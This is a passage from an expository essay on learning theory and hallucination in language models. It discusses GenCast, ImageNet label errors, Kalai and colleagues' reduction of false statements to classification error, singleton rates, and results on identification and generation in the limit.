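
P(X_1, …, X_T | X_0, X_−1) = Π P(X_{t+1} | X_t, X_{t−1})

with the product running from t = 0 to T − 1. A language model builds up a text in the same way, one token at a time, though GenCast's loss is not cross-entropy. It learns by removing random noise from examples of the next state.

GenCast's forecasts were more accurate than those of ENS, the leading European forecasting system, on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of quantity, altitude and time ahead, and were generally at least as well calibrated. Nobody labelled its training data, and it was trained only to predict what came next in a record. People would still call it an error if GenCast forecast sunshine and it rained, because the record it learned to predict is a record of the weather.

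Even this record is a reconstruction of the weather, called a reanalysis, that combines past observations with a physical model to fill the gaps. Price and colleagues left rainfall out of their main results because they did not trust the reanalysis on it. They also scored GenCast against one reconstruction and ENS against another. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which presents a later model, calls this a difference in "ground truth".

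### Two distinctions instead of one

These cases differ in where the target comes from and in whether the target is the fact users ask about or a stand-in for it. The word "supervised" conflates these two differences.

| | Target is the fact in question | Target is a stand-in for it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person supplies the target** | Accurate transcripts and translations | ImageNet labels taken from search queries; ratings of which chatbot answer people prefer |
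| **The target comes from the data** | The next state of the weather; the next token, if the question is how a text continues | The next token, if the question is what is true |

The next token appears twice because its place depends on the use. What people actually write is the fact in question for a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, but a stand-in when somebody asks the same model for the capital of Australia. Other cases are borderline. The M2M models' reference translations came from the web and were not written for the purpose, and GenCast's rainfall data arguably belong in the right-hand column.

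The thesis compares the top left of the table with the bottom right, so it changes both whether people label the data and how well the target tracks the fact. GenCast learns about the world without labellers, and ImageNet shows that using labellers doesn't guarantee that a model learns the truth. Whether a model learns the truth depends on how well its target tracks the fact, not on whether a person supplied the target.

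A defender can accept all this and reply that having a noisy measure of truth still differs from having none. About 88% of ImageNet's labels are right. When Northcutt and colleagues removed the errors they had found, the ranking of models on the whole test set hardly changed, so the labels were good enough for their main purpose of ranking models. Each label also records an answer to a definite question, such as what a picture shows, which is why seven people could correct 50,000 of them. No one has recorded whether a sentence on the web is a joke, a line of fiction or an honest report.

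The point about the question marks a real practical difference. Developers of a classifier know what each label is supposed to mean, so they can check it, while developers of a base model cannot do the same for each token in the corpus. But the reply works only if the text is no measure of truth at all, which is false in the Australian example. There the next token names the right city 70% of the time, as often as Sam's motorcycles have the right label. If 70% accuracy makes the motorcycle labels a noisy measure of truth, it makes the text one too. Text may well be much noisier than ImageNet, and on some subjects most of it may be wrong, but that would be a difference of degree.

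Even a perfect measure would not be enough, because a training loss can compare outputs only with the answers in the training set, and a model may have to respond to inputs unlike any in that set. The M2M models did worst in languages for which they had few examples, and no one could have learned this from their score on French.

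## Are false statements a form of classification error?

The M2M translation models often invented content in languages for which they had seen few reference translations. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models make many of their false statements for a similar reason, and that the theory of supervised learning already explains these errors. Their September 2025 paper, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, contains the strongest formal argument against the view that models trained without ground truth differ in kind from supervised models.

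The argument is a reduction, a proof that one problem is at least as hard as another. Here, generating only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting statements into valid and invalid, which is a supervised problem. If a base model fits its training text well but its probabilities are a poor guide to which statements are valid, it must generate some invalid ones, even if the training text contains no falsehoods.

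### Turning a language model into a classifier

The reduction starts with a set of plausible strings, such as all sentences that give some person a birthday. Kalai and colleagues divide the set into valid strings, V, and errors, E. They allow any definition of "valid" that puts each string in either V or E. To study hallucinations, they put every string with at least one plausible falsehood in E.

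A base model gives each string x a probability, p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the probability that a string sampled from the model is in E, the set of errors. The researchers assume that the distribution of the training text, p, contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, and they expect these to raise the model's error rate further.

They then define a supervised problem called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples come from the training text and are labeled "valid". The other half are errors picked at random with equal probability and labeled "error". A classifier that labeled everything valid would be wrong half the time.

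A language model doesn't output these labels, but anyone who can read its probabilities can turn it into a classifier. The rule is to call a string valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to call it an error otherwise. Writing err_iiv for this classifier's misclassification rate, the theorem is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures calibration with respect to the text. If A is the set of strings above the threshold, then

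δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

This is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. A second version of the theorem covers questions and answers. It uses the largest number of valid answers to any question and the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and sets the threshold at one divided by that smallest number of wrong answers.

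### A model that has learned 80% of birthdays

Suppose people ask a base model for birthdays, everyone is equally likely to come up, and the training text always answers with the right date. If we ignore 29 February, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. The model has learned the birthdays of 80% of people and gives those dates a probability of 1. For everyone else, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365.

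The resulting classifier makes no mistakes on people whose birthdays the model has learned. For the others, every date falls just below the threshold, so the classifier labels all 365 dates as errors and is wrong only about the actual birthday. Valid strings make up half of the Is-It-Valid task, and 20% of those concern people whose birthdays the model hasn't learned, so the misclassification rate is 0.10.

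| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | 0.5 × 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Valid answers per wrong answer | 1/364 | 0.003 |
| Calibration term δ | 0.80 − 0.80 | 0 |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − 0 | 0.197 |
| Actual error rate | 0.20 × 364/365 | 0.199 |

Kalai and colleagues also count "I don't know" as a valid answer. That makes two valid answers per person and lowers the bound slightly, to about 0.195.

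The model could not have done better on average by spreading its guesses differently. The training text contains nothing about the remaining 20% of people, so we can treat their birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. If the classifier labels k of a person's 365 dates valid, it rejects the right date with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts, on average, a share k/365 of the wrong dates. The task gives right and wrong dates equal weight, so the expected misclassification rate for that person is one half whatever k is. A supervised model with the same information about these people would have the same expected rate.

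### Why the bound holds

The proof treats strings above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it labels valid. The model generates each of these errors with probability greater than 1/|E|. In the Is-It-Valid task, each has probability only 1/(2|E|), because a total probability of 1/2 is split equally among all the errors. The errors above the threshold therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to its misclassification rate.

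Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid strings it rejects. In the birthday example, these strings make up 20% of the training text. If δ is zero, the model must also put 20% of its probability below the threshold. Only a little of this can go to valid strings, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

A model that fits its training text must produce specific, individually unlikely statements as often as the text does. If it cannot distinguish the true ones, it spreads the probability that the text gives to true statements over all the candidates, nearly all of which are false.

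### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

The bound would have no force if pretraining produced a large δ. To see why it normally doesn't, imagine multiplying the probability of every string above the threshold by a number s, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The cross-entropy loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln(1 − p̂(A) + s · p̂(A))

The slope of the loss at s = 1, where the probabilities are unchanged, is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. If 90% of the model's output lies above the threshold but only 80% of the text does, the slope is 0.10, so a slightly smaller s lowers the loss. Whenever δ is not zero, a small change in s in the right direction lowers the loss. If the network is flexible enough to make that change, δ must therefore be zero at a minimum of the loss.

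This is a weak form of calibration, since it compares the model with the text at only one threshold, but it is all the theorem requires. It also requires no knowledge. If a model gave every string in the set the same probability, no strings would be above the threshold and δ would be zero, but almost everything the model generated would be false.

### Saying "I don't know"

If the model in the birthday example says "I don't know" whenever it hasn't learned a person's birthday, its error rate is zero. The misclassification rate is still 0.10, because the classifier still rejects the right dates for those people. The bound still holds because δ has changed. All of the model's answers now lie above the threshold, compared with 80% of the answers in the text, so δ is 0.20.

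Cross-entropy heavily penalises a model for answering "I don't know" where the training text gives a date. If the model hasn't learned a birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is ln 365, or 5.9 nats. If it instead gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the dates, its loss is 10.5 nats. Pretraining on this text would therefore turn a model that outputs "I don't know" into one that guesses.

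Adding "I don't know" to the training text would help only a little. If the text gave that answer to 10% of the questions about these people, a calibrated model would do the same and guess the other 90% of the time, so its error rate would fall only from 0.199 to about 0.180. Writers admit ignorance when they don't know something themselves, but the model would have to admit it where its own training falls short. For example, an obituary writer usually knows when the person was born, so wouldn't write "I don't know" even if the model needed to.

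Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. To show that other language models can avoid them, they describe a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is a bad model of text. Even a base model could avoid errors by matching the distribution of error-free text exactly, which is out of reach in practice, or by only repeating passages from its training set, which would make it a bad model of new text. The theorem therefore applies to base models that fit their text well without having had the chance to learn every fact in its distribution, which is a fair description of the ones people build.

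Post-training can move a model away from the distribution of its training text, in which case the bound may no longer apply. Kalai and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. That fits the theory, but the choices are only the letters A to D, and Kalai and Vempala (2024) acknowledge in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibration on such questions differs from calibration over freely generated statements.

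A model that says "I don't know" about the right people is no longer calibrated to the text, but it can still be calibrated to the facts.

This lends some support to the thesis, whose sixth step was that more training of the same sort cannot remove false statements. The theorem implies this for facts that the text doesn't cover, because fitting the same text more closely makes the model guess. But the cause is missing information combined with a loss that rewards guessing, and the classifier trained on pet photographs labelled with birthdays would have both problems too, so neither is unique to language models.

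### Estimating what a model has not seen

In practice nobody knows what share of birthdays a model has had no chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate it with a method that originated with Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. The method uses a sample from a distribution to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next draw will be something new. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once.

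Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times. Fifty famous people account for 800 of the mentions, 16 each, and 200 other people appear once each. The estimate is 200/1,000, so about 20% of further mentions should concern somebody new. To see why this works, remove one of the 1,000 mentions at random. The person it concerned is missing from the other 999 exactly when that mention was their only one, which happens 20% of the time.

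The method is accurate for large samples. According to the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use, an estimate based on a million mentions has a 99% probability of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass.

Kalai and Vempala were the first to connect this method with hallucination. They considered "arbitrary" facts, which no rule determines, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that has learned from posts about lunches can suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences will invent lunches. They proved that a calibrated model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts is at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If half the posts about lunches describe a lunch mentioned nowhere else, a calibrated model should make up at least about half of the lunches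 it describes.

Their definition of calibration concerns the facts a text expresses rather than its individual tokens. They explain the choice with trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated word by word, yet hallucination was never a major problem for them because they mostly produce gibberish.

The 2025 paper extends this result to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know", and derives it from the reduction. It defines the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

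err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance in the sampling, and it weakens the bound considerably for smaller training sets. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and a δ of zero, the bound is about 0.19 for a billion training examples but only about 0.08 for a million. For ten thousand it is negative and therefore uninformative. The researchers also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate, for a billion examples, is at most about 0.20. For very large training sets, the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is therefore almost exactly the singleton rate.

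The algorithm just mentioned memorises every birthday in its training data, including those that appear only once, so it gets the singletons right and makes all its mistakes on people it has never seen. The singletons are used only to estimate how common such people are. The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people, so it is 20% in the example above, even though 200 of the 250 people are singletons.

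More data does not necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate passages from their training text, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once. So false statements about arbitrary facts may well persist at scale, which is one of the three tests for a difference in kind. But the missing mass is a property of the sample, and it limits a supervised learner in the same way.

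The evidence from actual models is mixed. They rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which fits, since nearly every capital appears many times in the training data. But invented references to books and articles are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, even though authors and libraries list the same publications in many places, so their singleton rate should be low. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but it means the singleton rate alone is a poor guide to which facts models will get wrong.

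### Errors that more facts would not fix

Classifiers can fail because information is missing or because the model cannot represent the pattern. A classifier that can only draw a straight line will never separate the inside of a circle from the outside, even with unlimited examples.

Kalai and colleagues describe a language model with the same kind of defect. A trigram model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" each time. Its prediction depends only on the words "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability, q, in both cases. Its error rate is 1 − q on the "She" sentence and q on the "He" sentence, which averages to one half for any q. Fixing this requires a longer context, because training on more text would not change the average.

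Kalai and colleagues use letter counting as a modern example. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the correct answer is 1. Models receive this word as a few tokens, not as letters, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. The researchers infer that V3 failed because it was a poor model for the task, not because it lacked the relevant facts. They attribute the invented references to a similar weakness, since a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database would.

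They also extend the argument to problems that are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key, and to questions unlike those in training. The theorem applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time. If the theorem is right, next-token prediction is not what makes language models produce falsehoods.

### Where the argument stops

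In ordinary supervised learning, the labels are available during training, but in the Is-It-Valid task the analyst adds them afterwards, and the base model never sees a string marked as an error. The word "error" obscures this important difference. The theorem relates a language model to a classifier built from the model's own probabilities, not to one trained on examples of both valid strings and errors, which might do better.

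Training on statements marked as errors would not help a model much with birthdays, because knowing 100 dates on which somebody was not born raises the chance of guessing the right one only from 1 in 365 to 1 in 265. Marked errors could help far more where there is a pattern to learn, and the theorem doesn't cover what a model loses by learning from positive examples alone.

The bound is also only a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose that, for every person, a model gives the right birthday a probability of 0.5 and one particular wrong date a probability of 0.5. The classifier labels both dates valid, so it misjudges only one of the 364 wrong dates, and the misclassification rate is about 0.001. All the probability lies above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound on the error rate is also zero. Yet half of the model's answers are false. Cross-entropy on error-free text would discourage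 this model, but the example shows that a base model can be nearly perfect at Is-It-Valid and still often make false statements. The abstract of the 2025 paper states that hallucinations "originate simply as errors in binary classification", which is more than the theorem proves.

The bound with the factor of two is also useless when a question has one right and one wrong answer, because |V|/|E| is then 1. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions with C options, in which the factor is 2(1 − 1/C), or 1 for true-or-false questions.

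Kalai and colleagues' most important assumption is that the training text contains no errors. Under this assumption, a statement's appearance in the text is equivalent to a label saying "valid", which Sam denies that web text provides. In the Australian example, "Sydney" has a probability of 0.30. If there are at least four plausible wrong answers, that is above the threshold, so the classifier labels it valid. Kalai and colleagues treat copied falsehoods as a separate problem and give no theorem for it, because they consider the similarity to wrong labels in classification self-evident. The mislabelled motorcycles showed that the similarity is real, but the reduction offers only an analogy for copied falsehoods, the case that worries Sam most.

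Abbott objects that developers train language models for fluency, not validity. That is a reasonable description of the training objective, but the reduction does not assume that the model aims at validity. Kalai and colleagues agree that training on text produces falsehoods, and they argue that the statistics behind many of them are already familiar from classifiers. The birthday example also counts against Abbott's view that there is no reason to expect a language model to tell valid statements from invalid ones. There, a model that had learned only from text would classify 90% of the Is-It-Valid examples correctly, although only because the text was free of errors.

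Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. It keeps the reduction and the singleton theorem but gives more prominence to their argument that common tests reward guessing. The abstract replaces the sentence about binary classification with the narrower claim that facts without repeated support in the training data lead to unavoidable errors, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not. Kalai and colleagues also write that empirical work by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the link between hallucinations, the singleton rate and calibration. The new version still describes any language model as implicitly answering "Is this response valid?" about each candidate. This is generous to the model, since the analyst sets the threshold and reads off the answer.

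The *Nature* version also states that models should be poorly calibrated after alignment, since they should not hallucinate. But poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination, because a model that merely became more confident in its guesses would lose its calibration and still hallucinate. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) return to Kalai and Vempala's original setting and find that hallucination is unavoidable there because of "innovation", the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model with some innovation almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated, while a model with none cannot. Saying "I don't know" avoids hallucination because it replaces a new claim with a stock phrase. Das and Srivastava also show that a larger corpus alone does not eliminate hallucination as long as the model still has some innovation.

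Both results assume that all statements missing from the corpus are equally likely to be facts, which suits birthdays much better than most knowledge. Under this assumption, the right answer to a sum that appears nowhere in the corpus would be no more likely than a wrong one, even though a model can learn the rules of addition. Kalai and Vempala therefore exclude arithmetic and other systematic facts from their claim. Das and Srivastava add that the framework has no semantic notion of truth. It counts any statement that the source of the corpus could produce as a "fact", so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a mistake in Wikipedia is a fact and a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain is a hallucination.

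## What can be learned from true examples alone?

Kalai and colleagues' reduction leaves open what a model loses by never seeing a statement marked as false. An older branch of learning theory studies that loss and provides the strongest formal support for the difference-in-kind thesis. Researchers have proved that some tasks cannot be learned from any number of true examples but can be learned once the data include labelled falsehoods.

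An invented example illustrates the results. It uses an endless numbered list of claims, at most one of which is false. In one possible world, every claim is true. For each number n, there is another possible world in which only claim n is false. The example follows the rules of the game that Li and colleagues study. An opponent secretly picks the world and shows true claims one at a time to a learner, which is any rule that turns examples into answers. The learner gets no feedback. The opponent may choose any order and repeat claims, but must eventually show every true one.

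### Working out which claims are true

In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked when a learner in this position could work out the full set of valid strings, which he called a language. The learner is given the candidate languages and guesses one after each example. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes, even if the learner can't tell when it has reached that point.

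Identification is impossible for the numbered claims. Suppose the opponent shows the claims in order, starting with claim 1. If this continued forever, every claim would be true, so the learner must eventually guess that they all are. Say it does so after claim 10. The opponent then holds back claim 11 and shows 12, 13 and the rest. If this continued forever, claim 11 would be false, so the learner must eventually guess that it is. The opponent then shows claim 11, carries on until the learner again guesses that every claim is true, and holds back the next claim. By repeating this forever, the opponent shows every claim, so all of them are true, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

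True examples alone cannot always identify the correct language, because some candidates lie inside others. An example rules out every candidate that lacks it, but never one that contains the correct language plus extra strings. In 1980, Dana Angluin gave the exact condition for success, which Li and colleagues restate. A learner can identify every language in a collection if and only if each language has a finite "tell-tale" set, meaning a set of its strings that no smaller candidate inside that language fully contains. The world in which every claim is true has no such set, because any finite set of claims leaves some out, and a world in which one of the omitted claims is false contains the whole set.

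Small changes to the example make identification possible. If exactly one claim is false, the learner can keep guessing the lowest-numbered claim not yet shown, and will eventually settle on the right one. A learner can also succeed if the valid strings are the multiples of an unknown number, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals that number. But Gold showed that identification fails even for some simple collections, such as the languages that very basic machines called finite automata can produce.

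Gold also proved that labels change this result. If every string appears with a label, valid or invalid, a learner can identify the correct language from any countable collection of candidates. A collection is countable if someone could number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. The languages that computer programs can define form a countable collection.

### Producing new true claims

In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan kept Gold's game but gave the learner an easier task. After each example, the learner only has to name a string, and it generates in the limit if, from some point on, every string it names belongs to the language and has not yet appeared as an example. They proved that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages, including collections for which identification fails.

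For the numbered claims, the learner can name a claim with a higher number than any it has seen. If claim 500 is false, the learner may name it before it sees an example numbered above 500. After that, every claim it names is true.

Most collections have no such order, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm works down a numbered list of candidate languages, considering one more after each example. It drops every candidate that is missing an example seen so far. From the rest, it keeps each one that is contained in all the remaining candidates earlier in the list. The languages it keeps are nested, and after a finite time they include the true one. The algorithm names a new string from the smallest of them, which by then is either the true language or part of it. If the list of candidates for the numbered claims starts with the world in which everything is true, the algorithm in effect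 treats the lowest-numbered unseen claim as false and names any other new claim.

These central theorems are mathematically secure. In *GenLimitLib*, Li and Zhang (2026) formalised Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result and central parts of Gold's and Angluin's work in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Later work in the field deserves more caution, because 14 of the 405 claims that Li and Zhang catalogued from 30 papers were inconsistent or contradicted as stated.

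Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem counts against the thesis. Their learner gets no feedback on whether the strings it produces are valid, yet it eventually produces only new, valid ones. So a missing truth signal does not by itself make falsehoods permanent. However, the learner's examples are all true, while the thesis is about text that contains some falsehoods.

### Generation and prediction

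The number of examples a generator needs can depend on which claims are true. If claim 500 is false, then 500 different true claims are enough, since at least one of them must have a number above 500. Li and colleagues call a collection of languages uniformly generatable if some fixed number of different examples is enough for every language in it. The numbered claims are not uniformly generatable, because after any fixed number of examples, whatever new claim the generator names might be the false one.

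Their general test uses the closure of the examples, which is the set of strings that belong to every candidate language consistent with them. A collection is uniformly generatable exactly when, for some number d, any d + 1 different examples of a language in it have an infinite closure. The generator can then safely name any string in the closure. For the numbered claims, the closure always contains only the claims already shown.

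Yet the numbered claims are very easy to learn from labelled data. A classifier that calls every claim true until it sees one labelled false makes at most one mistake. If the false claim comes up in 1% of random draws, a training set of 300 labelled draws has about a 95% chance of including it.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose each language consists of all the even numbers plus some finite set of odd ones. A generator can name a new even number every time and never make a mistake. A classifier must also judge odd numbers, and it can't infer the labels of some from the labels of others. If coin tosses decide which of 1,000 odd numbers belong to the language, and the training data cover 500 of them, the classifier can only guess about the rest. If it is tested equally on all 1,000, it will get about 25% wrong.

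Because of cases like these, Li and colleagues call uniform generation and prediction incomparable. They suggest that the best evidence of the difference may come from combining two collections. The union of two learnable collections is always learnable, but adding a single language to a uniformly generatable collection can break even a weaker guarantee that lets the number of examples depend on the language.

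The difference has little to do with truth labels. A generator that never repeats itself outputs the false numbered claim at most once, so it makes no more mistakes than the classifier. It fails the uniform test only because nobody can predict when it will make that mistake. Labels wouldn't fix this, since the next claim could be the false one even after a million claims labelled true. With the even numbers, the generator does better because it can choose what to output, while the classifier has to answer every question it is given. A chatbot that answers users' questions is closer to the classifier in this respect.

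### Checking a model for false statements

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a program can detect if a language model hallucinates, in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detector reads true statements, as in Gold's game, and can check whether any given statement is among the model's possible outputs. From some point on, it must correctly determine whether all those outputs are true.

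Suppose a model would assert every numbered claim. It hallucinates if any of the claims is false, and is safe otherwise. However many true claims the detector has read, both cases remain possible. The opponent can defeat the detector as before, by holding back a claim until the detector reports a hallucination and then showing that claim.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true examples is possible for a countable collection of languages exactly when identification is. If a learner can identify the language, a detector can compare the model's outputs with it. Conversely, a learner can run a detector on each candidate language as if the candidate were a model's output. True examples eventually rule out any candidate that lacks a true statement, and the detector eventually flags any candidate that contains a false one, so the lowest-numbered candidate that passes both tests is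 eventually the true language. The paper wrongly gives the multiples of an unknown number as a collection for which detection is impossible. The greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies the language, so detection is possible by the paper's theorem.

If the detector instead receives all statements, true and false, with correct labels, detection is possible for every countable collection. The detector reports a hallucination once it finds a statement labelled false among the model's possible outputs, and until then it reports none. For the numbered claims, one false label is enough to establish a hallucination. If all the claims are true, the detector is right from the start, although it can never confirm this.

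This is the strongest theorem in support of the thesis. In the game, learners given only true examples lack something that learners given labels have, and more true text or computing power can't make up for it. This satisfies the tests of absence and persistence. But the theorem is about the data, not the type of model. A classifier given examples of only one category would face the same limit, and a language model could escape it if post-training supplied labelled falsehoods. The photograph sorter gets negative examples from its ordinary labels, because a picture labelled "pet" is also an example of something that is not a car.

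The impossibility also depends on requiring the detector to judge infinitely many outputs at once. A detector can eventually judge any single statement correctly from true examples alone by calling it false until it appears among them. The same method works for a model with finitely many possible outputs. It would work very badly in practice, since the detector would call every true statement false if it had not yet appeared among its examples.

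Karbasi and colleagues write that their results support training on human feedback. That is plausible, but their theorem assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a correct label. They leave open how many labelled false statements a detector needs and what happens if some of the labels are wrong.

### The cost of covering everything

A generator can avoid falsehoods by sticking to a few safe statements. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their own algorithm tends to do this, starting broad and narrowing as it avoids more errors. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) examines whether this loss of breadth is avoidable, defining breadth as the ability to produce every valid string that was not in the training data.

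They prove that if identification is impossible for a collection, no generator in a very broad class can combine breadth with validity. The class includes any program that writes one token at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each, so it covers language models, even when they use tools such as a code interpreter. The idea behind the proof is that if a generator's possible outputs exactly matched the unseen valid strings, anyone who could check which strings it was able to produce could use it to identify the language. When the training data also includes labelled falsehoods, a generator can combine breadth with validity for every countable collection.

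The numbered claims show why breadth conflicts with avoiding falsehoods. If all the claims are true, a generator with breadth must be able to output every claim missing from its training data. But if one of those missing claims is false, the same generator will be able to output a falsehood.

In this example, a generator can avoid falsehoods while withholding very little. Suppose it can assert any unseen claim except the lowest-numbered unseen claim. It eventually asserts only true claims, and from then on it never withholds more than one unseen truth at a time. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that missing a finite number of valid strings is no easier than missing none, but only for generators whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. If every claim is true, that result does not cover this generator, because the claim it withholds keeps changing.

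Researchers have since found that a generator can avoid errors and still cover much of the true language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that, in the long run, covers at least half of the language, whatever countable collection it comes from. Half is the best possible guarantee, because the generator may not repeat the opponent's examples, and the opponent can use up the other half.

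These definitions of breadth and validity also don't account for how often a model produces each string. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a language model can produce any string at all unless developers cut off the unlikely tokens. It then has full breadth and counts as hallucinating, even if it would almost never produce a falsehood. Users care about how often falsehoods occur, and a theorem about possible outputs puts no lower limit on that frequency.

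Two papers from 2026 come closer to measuring frequency. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* defines success by precision, the share of the output that is valid, and recall, the share of the language that the output covers. Panigrahi and colleagues let a generator make errors forever as long as the long-run share of errors in its output stays below a limit. For any limit above zero, they construct a collection of languages that a generator can handle at that error rate but not at a lower one. All such collections are uncountable, so they must contain languages that no computer program can define, and it is unclear how much this reveals about text written by people.

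### From the game to real text

Training corpora aren't arranged in the worst possible order, but the impossibility result of Kalavasis and colleagues holds even when the examples are random samples from an unknown distribution. Random samples do help with generation if breadth isn't required, since the chance of failure then falls exponentially with the number of examples.

Random order doesn't solve the problem because the learner doesn't know how often people would mention each true claim. A claim that never appears may be false or merely obscure. If the learner knew that people would mention claim 17 in 1% of texts if it were true, then its absence from 1,000 independent texts would be strong evidence against it, because a true claim would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being missing from all of them. Real text offers some evidence of this sort about common things, such as the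 spelling of everyday words, but almost none about obscure facts.

Assuming that the text contains no errors makes the game easier than real training. In the version where exactly one claim is false, the learner can find it by looking for the lowest-numbered missing claim. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, point out that a single wrong example ruins this method and any other. The text can then contain every claim, whichever one is false. Omissions cause a similar problem. If neither claim 4 nor claim 9 ever appears, either could be the false one. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) notes that when the text may omit valid strings, naming the exact language is no longer a meaningful goal.

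Generation is less affected by both problems. Naming a claim beyond all those seen still works if the text contains the false claim or omits some true ones, as long as new claims keep appearing. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) gives exact conditions for several versions of the game with errors, omissions or feedback. But one wrong example in an endless text is very different from the Australian corpus, where 30% of the relevant passages name the wrong city.

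The positive results about generation are weaker when the generator has to respond to prompts. The strategy of naming ever higher-numbered claims works because the generator can choose which claims to output, so it doesn't help a user who asks whether claim 17 is true. Li and colleagues extend the game to prompts, but their generator has to succeed on a prompt only after it has seen enough valid responses to that prompt. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version is stricter and includes prompts the generator has never seen. Both assume that there is always an unused valid response, which suits a request for a poem better than a question about somebody's birthday. Karbasi and colleagues leave prompts out but expect their results to extend to prompted generation.

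Real text also contains contradictions, which can sometimes replace labels. In the model of Li, Jiang and colleagues, the learner sees pairs of claims and knows that exactly one claim in each pair is true, but not which one. If exactly one numbered claim is false, every pair must include it, so a learner that sees the pairs (3, 17) and (8, 17) can infer without any labels that claim 17 is false. The learner can find the false claim even if a finite number of the pairs are wrong. But pairs can't distinguish between two candidate worlds that disagree on every claim, because each pair fits both. And if the number of wrong pairs can grow without limit, however slowly, an opponent can make any two candidates indistinguishable.

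Explicit denials are more informative because they are true statements that mark other statements as false, as in "Sydney is not the capital of Australia." If the language in the game includes a denial of every false claim, a complete list of true statements contains the same information as a labelled list, so identification and detection become possible from true examples alone. They also become possible if the learner knows that each question has exactly one right answer. For example, if everyone has one birthday, no candidate world lies inside another, and each true date rules out the 364 others. Sam's claim that labels for truth do not exist in text "even implicitly" is therefore too strong.

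But no corpus comes close to a complete list. People mostly deny things that somebody has said or might believe, so denials cover popular misconceptions far better than details a model might make up. The rule of one birthday per person helps only with people whose birthdays the text mentions, which is why the singleton rate matters. Some subjects have no such rule. A bibliography lists papers that exist, but it does not rule out one more paper with a plausible title, just as no true numbered claim rules out another. This may be partly why language models invent references so readily.

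## When does predicting text favour true statements?

A learner without labels can detect some false statements through contradictions, denials and rules such as one birthday per person. True claims may also appear more often than false ones, follow a pattern that errors lack, or come from sources that a model can identify as reliable. Any of these would lead next-token training to give true statements more probability, even though the loss has no term for truth. However, each holds only for some text.

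### Repetition

In the Australian example, a program that always picks the most probable token answers correctly every time, even though the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30. A program can also favour the most probable token without always picking it, using a setting called temperature, τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the probabilities 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.84 and 0.16, and at 0.2 they become 0.99 and 0.01.

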